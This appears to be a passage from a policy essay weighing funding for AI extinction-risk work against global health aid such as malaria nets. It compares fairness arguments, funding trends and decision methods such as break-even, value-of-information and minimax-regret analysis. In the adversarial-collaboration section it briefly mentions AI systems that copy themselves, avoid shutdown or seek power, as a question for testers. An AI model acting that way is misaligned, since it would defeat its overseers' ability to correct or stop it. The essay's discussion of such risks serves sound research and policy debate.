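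These weights depend on who gains health, not on who created the danger. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but the companies building the most advanced AI are mostly in the United States and China. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which no African or South American country was represented. It also reports that about 90% of people in Mozambique have no internet access. A family there faces the same risk of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco but has benefited far less from AI. A common principle of fairness is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. This supports charging AI companies for safety work, but not taking the money from health aid.

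### A sick child and a small risk to everyone

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people will send money for an operation to save a six-year-old girl, but hardly react to news that worse hospitals will slightly raise the death rate. The girl is an identifiable victim. The people who would die because of worse hospitals are just as real, but they are called statistical victims because nobody knows who they are.

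Unlike a child in hospital with malaria, the children saved by bed nets can't be identified, even afterwards. By GiveWell's figures for Uganda, a net has about a 1 in 150 chance of saving the child who sleeps under it. Health agencies still pay for nets and vaccines, because many more children would die if the agencies waited to see who fell ill. Being unable to name the victims of a future AI catastrophe is therefore a poor reason to put them last.

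The size of each person's stake is a better reason. Some philosophers think we should compare claims one person at a time, and that no number of small claims can outweigh a much larger one. If the specialists and the forum post are right, $276 million of AI work improves each person's chance of survival by 1 in 36,000. The child's 1 in 150 is about 240 times as large. On this view the child comes first, even though billions of people would each get the smaller benefit.

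Comparing claims after a disaster gives a different answer, because in an extinction 8.2 billion people would each lose their life, just as the child does. Philosophers disagree about which comparison is right. If we consider only the risks beforehand, we might accept a long series of small risks that together kill more people than malaria does. But considering only the deaths afterwards ignores the much greater danger the child is in now.

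A compromise is to add up everyone's claims but give extra weight to people in the greatest danger. On the same assumptions, the AI work saves an expected 228,000 lives and the nets save 67,000. The nets would be the better choice if each child's life counted more than about 3.4 times as much as a life saved by the AI work.

### The charge of diversion

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already does harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. One is that doomsday talk encourages countries to race to develop AI, which benefits the companies developing it. The other is that a small group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion of regulation.

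Jecker and colleagues also think that concern about extinction diverts attention from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan on where effective altruist reasoning leads: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" Her question is about money for malaria, but most of the evidence is about attention to AI's current harms.

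Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, a second read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the second and third, they rated how likely each kind of harm was and how large its impact would be.

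Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People in all groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant. A large drop in concern therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

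Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, or show how a minister divides limited staff between problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while public concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction may take little of the public's attention, although a few donors and officials have far more influence over budgets than the public does.

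Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the AI investment boom. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

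The philosopher Huw Price thinks the *Nature* editorial put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. In 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, warned against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected to a delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing seven people. NASA's management was aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but NASA engineers surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100.

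Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to the highest acceptable risk from AI. The superforecasters' 0.4% is 40,000 times higher, though it covers most of a century rather than a single flight. Dismissing the risk would therefore require very strong evidence that it is tiny, and Price doubts that *Nature* had the expertise to provide it. He accepts that the principle could go too far and prohibit almost anything, as in Pascal's mugging, but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny.

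This is a good argument against dismissing the subject, but a weaker one for moving health money to it. A false alarm in an emergency department leads to some unnecessary tests and perhaps a night in a bed. If a funder spent the $276 million on AI safety instead of nets and there turned out to be no danger, about 67,000 people would have died whom the nets could have saved. When both mistakes are deadly, both sides bear the burden of proof. Price's principle is easier to apply to measures that take nothing from patients, such as requiring AI companies to test their models. Price wants the same community to work on near and distant risks, partly because regulation has to deal with both.

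### Whether the two causes share a budget

Health aid has fallen steeply while spending on AI safety has grown. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports that total health aid fell by 12% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026. Britain made the largest cut in 2026, $891 million (37%), followed by the United States at $668 million (8%). In low-income countries, total health spending per person fell by an average of 3% a year from 2024 to 2026, even though governments there increased their own spending per person by 8% a year.

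OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that direct health aid from donor governments, the only kind it covers, will fall by $5 billion to $8 billion from 2024 to 2026. Malaria funding is set to fall by 60%. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate that the fall in American aid payments may cause between 500,000 and one million deaths.

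There is little sign that AI caused these cuts. Britain and Germany moved money to defence, according to Newswav's *Countries slash global health aid for poorer countries to lowest level* (2025), a reprint of a Euronews story. American health aid comes out of the foreign aid budget. Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would provide $50 billion in foreign aid for the year, including $9.4 billion for health.

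Much of the money for AI safety comes from private donors. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, a total that includes some double counting. If all of it went to health instead, it would offset 23% to 37% of the OECD's projected fall in government aid.

At Coefficient Giving, however, the two causes do compete for money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It also greatly increased its health giving over the same period, raising its 2026 allocation to GiveWell’s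 recommendations from a planned $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

Funding for both causes could grow because the donors were giving more in total, but a dollar spent on one is unavailable for the other. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving relaxed its minimum standard for health grants from one healthy year per $50 to one per $100. At that rate, each $1 million it gives to AI safety instead of health means about 10,000 fewer healthy years. The loss is smaller if the donors would otherwise have kept some of the money or given it to another cause.

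AI also brings money to global health. Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Coefficient Giving also cites faster AI progress as one reason to spend on health sooner, because it thinks AI might make the world so rich that aid will be needed less later.

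### Who should decide

People who disagree about what is fair may still accept a decision if they think the process was fair. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for decisions about limited health care:

1. **Public reasons.** The decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
2. **Relevance.** Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting health needs with limited money.
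3. **Appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can revise it in the light of new evidence.
4. **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

A funder that relied on the 2022 forecasting tournament could partly meet the first condition, because the organisers published the estimates and many of the arguments. But the specialists' 3% is the median of private judgements that they reached for different reasons. A Congolese parent who asked why the figure was 3% rather than 0.3% could get a summary of the debate, but not a calculation to check.

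The second condition is harder to meet. The chance that everyone dies is clearly relevant to health, and a forecasting panel doesn't have to represent the public to be accurate. But representation matters when the same small group also decides how much risk is acceptable, or how much future generations count. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, and Jecker and colleagues object that people in that movement and the technology industry are too alike to speak for humanity. They point to African ethical traditions that emphasise solidarity and allow some partiality towards people alive now. Some speakers at Pratt and colleagues' workshop wanted communities' needs to shape national priorities for health research, and national priorities to shape global ones, whereas a probability from a small international panel reaches a health ministry from the top down.

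Appeals need evidence that could change the decision. A drug company that NICE turns down can return with a new trial. Someone who thinks the 3% estimate is ten times too high can offer better arguments, but no observation before 2100 is likely to settle the question. An agency could partly fix this by commissioning new forecasts every year from different panels and explaining any change.

Enforcement depends mostly on who is spending the money. Courts and parliaments can hold a public agency to its rules, but private foundations answer mainly to their donors. Coefficient Giving has sped up its grants for AI safety and biosecurity, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy should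 support causes that have a strong ethical argument but might not win a majority vote. Another AI safety funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, set up a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to comment on disputed grants, but Manifund notes that the panel cannot block them.

Acting quickly on AI risk may be sensible if the danger is only a few years away. Foundations that buy bed nets are also no easier to hold to account than those that fund work on AI risk. Congolese parents can't vote on GiveWell's grants, for example, though surveys can at least show whether the nets worked. A health ministry has less excuse for being unaccountable, because it spends public money. It could take forecasters' advice on how likely a disaster is, but leave the decision about what care to give up to a body that answers to the patients who would go without it.

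## Alternatives to a single ranking

A body accountable to patients would still need a way to weigh forecast risks against existing diseases, and ranking everything by a single number is only one option. Safety regulators, pandemic planners and some foundations use procedures that need rougher probabilities or none, though these all still require someone to make a judgement.

### Working backwards from the price

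Break-even analysis runs the usual calculation in reverse. Instead of estimating how much risk a programme removes, the analyst works out how much it would have to remove to be worth its price. Suppose a funder will pay up to $100 per DALY averted, which is Coefficient Giving's current minimum standard for health grants. A $1 billion programme then has to avert 10 million DALYs. Extinction would take 410 billion life-years from people now alive, so the programme has to lower its probability by

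10 million ÷ 410 billion ≈ 0.000024

or about 0.0024 percentage points, which is one chance in 41,000. A funder who could otherwise buy bed nets at $50 per DALY should insist on twice that. An American regulator who values a life at $10 million and counts only Americans would need the programme to save 100 people, so a cut of one in 3.3 million would be enough.

Setting the target doesn't require agreement on the probability of extinction, but an estimate of it helps in judging whether the target is realistic. If the risk is 3%, the $1 billion has to remove 0.08% of it, so a 1% relative cut can cost up to about $12 billion. If the risk is 0.4%, a 1% relative cut can cost only $1.6 billion. Guesses at the actual cost of a 1% cut run from $1 billion to $900 billion, with none between $3 billion and $100 billion. People who disagree about the cost might therefore still agree on whether it is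 above or below $12 billion.

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, has for years recommended this method to American agencies under the name of threshold analysis. A draft revision in 2023 suggested it for catastrophes when officials can estimate the damage but not how far a rule would change the odds. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, writes that the government completed the revision that November and withdrew it in January 2025. Robinson adds that agencies often ignore the guidance, and that some analyses of major rules contain no figures for benefits at all. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that an analysis can go badly wrong if it leaves out dangers that nobody can quantify, such as runaway AI.

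An analyst can leave one uncertain number open and calculate the value at which the decision would change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calculates how valuable the distant future would have to be to justify pausing science for a year. The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament imply that new technology adds an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year. At that risk, the future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years of life at today's population and living standards. The experts' answers imply a risk of 1 in 4,375 a year, at which 100 to 500 years would be enough.

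A break-even figure settles the comparison only when it is extremely easy or extremely hard to reach. The $400 billion American programme, for example, can't match bed nets because it would have to remove more than the whole risk. The break-even figure for $1 billion of AI work, one chance in 41,000, is at neither extreme, so somebody still has to judge whether the work would achieve it.

### Paying to find out first

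Sometimes the best use of money is research that could change the decision. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much to spend on that research. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of perfect information as the expected benefit of learning every uncertain input exactly. Analysts can also estimate the value of learning a single input or collecting a dataset of a given size.

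Health economists routinely estimate how much further research is worth. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* looks at HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa in which someone watches patients take their drugs. The researchers calculated what perfect information would be worth for one patient, then multiplied it by the roughly 1.6 million patients at high risk of missing doses. The result is the most anyone should pay for further research on whether the treatment is good value for money.

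In this invented example, a funder can spend $1 billion on either nets or AI work. The nets would avert 20 million DALYs. The AI work has a 20% chance of being effective, in which case it would lower the probability of extinction by 0.02 percentage points and avert an expected 82 million DALYs. It has an 80% chance of doing nothing. On average the AI work averts 16.4 million DALYs, so the funder should buy nets.

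Now suppose that research could reveal in advance whether the AI work is effective. The funder would pay for the AI work if the answer was yes, and buy nets if it was no:

(0.2 × 82 million) + (0.8 × 20 million) = 32.4 million DALYs

If the research has to come out of the same $1 billion, the funder could spend up to $383 million on it. At that limit, the remaining $617 million would do as much good, on average, as $1 billion spent on nets.

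Real studies make mistakes. The next table shows what less reliable studies would be worth.

| How often the study is right | DALYs averted if the study were free (millions) | Most the funder should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 32.4 | $383 million |
| 80% of the time | 26.7 | $251 million |
| 60% of the time | 21.0 | $49 million |
| 55% of the time | 20.0 | Nothing |

The AI work beats nets only if it has a more than 24% chance of being effective. A favorable result from a study that is right 80% of the time would raise that chance from 20% to 50%. A favorable result from a study that is right 55% of the time would raise it only to 23%, so the funder would buy nets whatever the study found.

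For AI, it is hard to find research that would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030. The worried group ended with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. One of the strongest questions was whether independent testers would find AI systems with dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the participants expected even a top question to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

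The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in getting AI to do what people intend, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI caught seeking power. Research that satisfied one group might not change the other's views.

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters, turned their ideas into 75 questions, and had eight skilled forecasters score them. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and draw an ineffective response. Learning the answer would be about 6% as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction. Funders can hardly plan around that question, because a yes would come only after many people had died.

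AI models have not been much better at finding questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for questions whose answers would help predict 293 events traded on a prediction market, then measured how far the market moved when each answer arrived. The three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that measured market movements at random moments, though newer models have since overtaken them.

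These projects measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty, which is different from how much it improves a decision. Dai and colleagues use the formula

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the current probability of the event and q is the chance that the answer to the question is yes. A yes would change p to p₁, and a no would change it to p₀. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. Suppose the probability of extinction is 3%, and the answer to a question, equally likely to be yes or no, would move it to 5% or 1%. By this formula, the answer would remove just under 6% of the uncertainty on average, about as much as the best question in *Conditional Trees*.

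Yet learning the size of the risk could be worthless to a funder. At the lowest guessed price, $1 billion for a 1% relative cut in the risk, AI work saves healthy years more cheaply than bed nets if the risk is above about 0.5%. The funder would therefore choose AI work whether the risk was 1%, 3% or 5%. A study of what safety work achieves could be worth far more, even if we learned nothing from it about the size of the risk.

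Value-of-information analysis still depends on a starting probability, 20% in the example, which is itself a guess. It also has to allow for delay, because a ten-year study has little value if the disaster may come in five.

### Testing policies in thousands of futures

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think it misleads people to attach probabilities to disasters like nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots". Robust decision making is a method that doesn't need such probabilities. Analysts simulate thousands of futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than trying to predict which one will happen.

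Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Reopening California*, used it to test rules for lifting COVID-19 restrictions as the state rolled out vaccines. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose the outcomes that mattered, mainly deaths and days under restrictions, and 78 possible rules. Each rule tightened or loosened restrictions according to how many people were infected.
2. They listed what nobody knew, such as how well vaccines would stop transmission, how fast immunity would fade and how contagious new variants would be. They combined 200 sets of guesses about these with 100 versions of their model that fitted past deaths, which gave 20,000 futures.
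3. They ran every rule in every future, 1.56 million runs in all.
4. They calculated each rule's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it did than the best rule for that future.
5. They compared the rules by the level of regret that each stayed within in three-quarters of the futures, and looked for rules that another rule beat on every outcome.

The next table gives four of the results.

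| Rule | Regret: deaths per 100,000 people | Regret: days under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, close to California's | 12 | 238 |
| Four times as cautious, then relaxed sharply in late September 2021 | 5 | 225 |
| Most cautious rule throughout | 0 | 252 |
| Least cautious rule throughout | 93 | 73 |

The fixed thresholds did worse on both outcomes than the rule that started strict and relaxed later, so California could reject them without deciding how many days of restrictions a life is worth. California would have to make that judgment to choose between the most and the least cautious rules, and Nascimento de Lima and colleagues deliberately left this choice to politicians.

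They knew of few earlier uses of the method for infectious disease, though *Incorporating social determinants of health into agent-based models of HIV transmission* also recommends it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes it for AI risk, along with plans that change as events unfold. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar thinking to American strategy. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its future options open, rather than on winning a race or slowing one down.

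A health ministry could compare its options across scenarios that differ in when dangerous AI arrives, whether the main danger is misuse or loss of control, and whether safety research works. Disease surveillance would probably do acceptably in many of these scenarios, because it also catches natural outbreaks. Research on loss of control might do extremely well in a few and achieve nothing in the rest.

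This makes the result depend on the scoring rule. If 600 of 20,000 futures (3%) end in extinction, a score based on the best three-quarters of each policy's results would exclude them all. A score based on the worst result would depend on a single future. An average would give every future the same weight, which amounts to assigning probabilities after all. The California researchers could change their scoring rule without changing their main conclusion, but a ministry that included extinction among its futures probably couldn't.

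The other weakness is that there are no data for fitting a model that links safety grants to extinction, whereas Nascimento de Lima and colleagues could fit their model to California's recorded deaths.

Some versions of the method set a minimum standard instead of comparing regret. In *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021) distinguish robust control, which prepares for the worst case, from robust satisficing, which looks for the policy that stays good enough over the widest range of conditions, and they prefer satisficing. But sometimes no policy is good enough in every future. *Science and policy in extremis*, a study of Britain's early response to COVID-19, notes that the strictest suppression would have ended in a devastating epidemic unless a vaccine, a good treatment or effective contact tracing became available. A minimum standard is even harder to meet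 for extinction risks, because in some futures no policy would prevent extinction.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Two older rules also need no probabilities. Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

The next table applies them to a funder with $1 billion. It lists outcomes in millions of healthy years, relative to a future with no programme and no disaster. Nets add 20 million healthy years, or only 5 million if a disaster in 20 years kills the children they saved.

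| What happens | Payoff, nets | Payoff, AI work | Regret, nets | Regret, AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster is coming | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A disaster is coming and the AI work stops it | −409,995 | 0 | 409,995 | 0 |
| A disaster is coming and nothing stops it | −409,995 | −410,000 | 0 | 5 |
| The AI work causes a disaster | 20 | −410,000 | 0 | 410,020 |

Suppose the funder considers only two possibilities: either no disaster is coming, or one is coming and the AI work would stop it. Both rules then favour the AI work. The funder's regret would be 409,995 million healthy years if it bought nets and the disaster came, but at most 20 million if it funded the AI work.

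If the funder adds the possibility of an unstoppable disaster, maximin switches to favouring nets. Humanity dies in the worst case either way, but the nets give some children a few more years first, which is an odd reason to spend $1 billion on them. Minimax regret still favours AI work, because how the money is spent makes little difference when the disaster is unstoppable.

Adding the possibility that AI work causes a disaster makes minimax regret switch as well, by a margin of 25 million in 410 billion. Neither rule uses the probabilities of these outcomes, so the result would be the same even if the AI work had a one in a trillion chance of backfiring and a one in ten chance of succeeding.

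These rules require a judgement about which possibilities to list, and for extinction that judgement determines the result. A funder could list only realistic possibilities, but deciding what counts as realistic is a rough way of using probabilities. The precautionary principle, which tells governments to act strongly against extreme threats even when nobody knows their probability, has a similar problem. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) calls it "practically indeterminate" for extreme risks and prefers ordinary cost-benefit analysis accompanied by a written justification.

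Minimax regret is more useful when the possible losses are closer in size, as they are when decision-makers are unsure which forecast to believe.

### Separate budgets

Under worldview diversification, a funder sets a separate budget for each of several views about what does the most good. Coefficient Giving adopted this policy when it was called Open Philanthropy. One argument for it is that each view's best opportunities run out, so the last dollar given to a favourite cause may do less good than the first dollar given to another. Another is that supporters of different views would agree in advance to share the money if they didn't know which of them would end up controlling it.

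Fixed budgets can reduce the benefit from the same amount of money. CGD compares two imaginary clinics in a low-income country. One offers the four most cost-effective treatments, regardless of disease, and averts 117 DALYs per $1,000. The other must spend its money on HIV, and its four best treatments avert only 52 DALYs per $1,000. Separate budgets for AI risk and health could waste money in the same way, but nobody knows which of the two has the better opportunities.

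Minimax regret is one way to set the shares for separate budgets, which addresses the usual objection that the shares are arbitrary. The next table is based on the forum post's price for AI work and the assumption that neither AI work nor nets become less effective as spending grows. Benefits and regret are in millions of healthy years.

| Use of $1 billion | Benefit if the risk is 0.4% | Benefit if the risk is 3% | Largest regret |
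|---|---|---|---|
| All nets | 20.0 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| All AI work | 5.5 | 41.7 | 14.5 |
| Half each | 12.7 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| 40% nets, 60% AI work | 11.3 | 33.0 | 8.7 |

Giving 40% to nets and 60% to AI work minimizes the largest possible regret. This split is never the best choice in hindsight, but it limits the damage from trusting the wrong forecasters.

However, the 60% depends on the price of reducing the risk. At Jones's price of $900 billion for a 1% relative cut, nets are better whichever forecast is right, and the share for AI work falls to zero. The funder no longer has to pick an arbitrary share, but still has to choose between two guesses about the price.

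Giving each worldview an equal share doesn't help either, because whoever draws up the list could double the money for AI by entering misuse and loss of control as separate worldviews. Separate budgets therefore require a judgement about which views deserve one and how large each should be. But they prevent the whole fund from moving between causes whenever a new forecast changes one uncertain number.

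### Limits on the danger

Safety regulators usually start by deciding how much danger people should have to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed its approach after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. The operator pays for these measures, so they don't compete with hospitals for money.

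The superforecasters' 0.4% estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 19,000 for each person. That falls in the middle range, so AI companies would have to keep reducing it. The AI specialists' 3% is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is four times the limit, so a regulator who believed it would have to stop the activity.

Dam engineers also limit the probability of a failure according to how many people it would kill. Under the US Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines, a failure that would kill ten people should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and one that would kill 1,000 should have less than a 1 in 1 million chance. Extending the same rule to 8.2 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion a year. Either forecast for AI is hundreds of millions of times higher than that limit, although the engineers never meant the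 rule to cover losses that large, and no developer could prove that its technology met such a limit.

A limit can also take account of benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this with its 0.28% ceiling on extinction risk, which is far higher than the limit for dams, partly because the planner in its model expects large benefits from the technology. Someone has to decide how much risk people should accept in exchange for a benefit, and who speaks for those who would bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

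Regulators also need an estimate of the actual risk to compare with the limit. For a nuclear plant, engineers calculate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, many of which they can test. AI developers have no comparable list of parts. A regulator could instead limit something measurable, such as how much a model helps a tester trying to design a pathogen. That would be easier to enforce, but the regulator would have to guess how the test result relates to the danger.

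If officials treat every risk below a limit as safe, they may also ignore dangers they have underestimated. Phillips-Robins notes that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero, and proposes telling agencies not to dismiss a risk just because its probability is below a fixed threshold.

A limit appeals to health ministries mainly because the companies that create the danger bear the cost, so no money has to come from malaria programs. The main drawback is that most health ministries have no power over those companies. If only one country enforces a limit, the work may also move elsewhere.

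### Several criteria at once

Health agencies already consider things that a cost per DALY leaves out. In multi-criteria analysis, they choose several criteria, score each option on all of them, and usually add up the weighted scores. In a deliberative process, a committee discusses the evidence and reaches a judgement without a fixed formula. NICE's committees, for instance, start from the cost per QALY but also hear from doctors and patients.

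*A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects* combines the two. Analysts using the framework ask different groups what they care about and accept imprecise answers, because the facts about a new pandemic are uncertain and the groups want different things.

Adding up the scores produces a single ranking again, but its assumptions are harder to see. Suppose an official scores nets 9 out of 10 for strength of evidence and 1 for preventing catastrophe, while AI work gets 2 and 9. With equal weights, AI work ranks higher, by 11 points to 10. If evidence counts double, nets rank higher, by 19 to 13. Criteria can also overlap. Those suggested at Pratt and colleagues' workshop on research priorities included both equity and the needs of disadvantaged groups, and a formula that scored them separately could count the same concern twice.

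An agency can avoid this by leaving the scores apart. The next table sets AI beside malaria without ranking them.

| | Malaria | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected burden, DALYs a year | 51.6 million | 22 million to 164 million |
| Largest loss at one time | Similar every year | 410 billion life-years |
| Evidence for the burden | Recorded deaths and models | Forecasters' opinions |
| Cost per healthy year saved | About $50 for nets in Congo | $8 to $7,500 if the risk is 3% |
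| Who can do most about it | Health ministries and aid donors | AI companies and the governments that regulate them |

A minister who reads this table can see that the expected burdens overlap but the evidence behind them differs greatly. The minister still has to decide which to fund, and may look only at the first row if rushed. The choice of rows can also bias the comparison, since omitting the evidence would favor AI and omitting the largest loss would favor malaria.

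Phillips-Robins suggests something similar for American agencies. Each would keep a register of the extreme risks in its field and report every year on their probability and size, the uncertainty in both, and what could be done. A health ministry could publish a register like this beside its burden table. The ministry would then consider AI regularly without having to present an estimate of its burden as a count of actual deaths.

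A committee can weigh such a table sensibly, but it can also defer to its most confident member. It has no more evidence about extinction than the forecasters did, and they hardly changed their minds in four months of discussion. Deliberation is better suited to questions of value, such as how much evidence to demand before diverting money from patient care.

### Using them together

Several of these methods cover each other's gaps. Break-even analysis identifies the question that matters, such as whether a 1% relative cut in risk costs more or less than $12 billion. Value-of-information analysis can then show how much to spend on answering it. A committee could choose the futures for a robust decision exercise and judge the trade-offs that remain. A government could also require AI companies to meet a limit at their own expense while its health ministry keeps ranking treatments by cost per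 DALY.

Other pairs of rules conflict. By expected value, the funder in the value-of-information example should buy nets, because the AI work has only a 20% chance of succeeding and averts fewer DALYs on average. By minimax regret, the funder should choose the AI work. Buying nets could avert 62 million fewer DALYs than the AI work would have if it succeeded, while choosing the AI work could avert at most 20 million fewer than nets. An agency therefore has to decide before it sees the results whether to use probabilities, because if it picks its rule afterwards, it can justify either grant.
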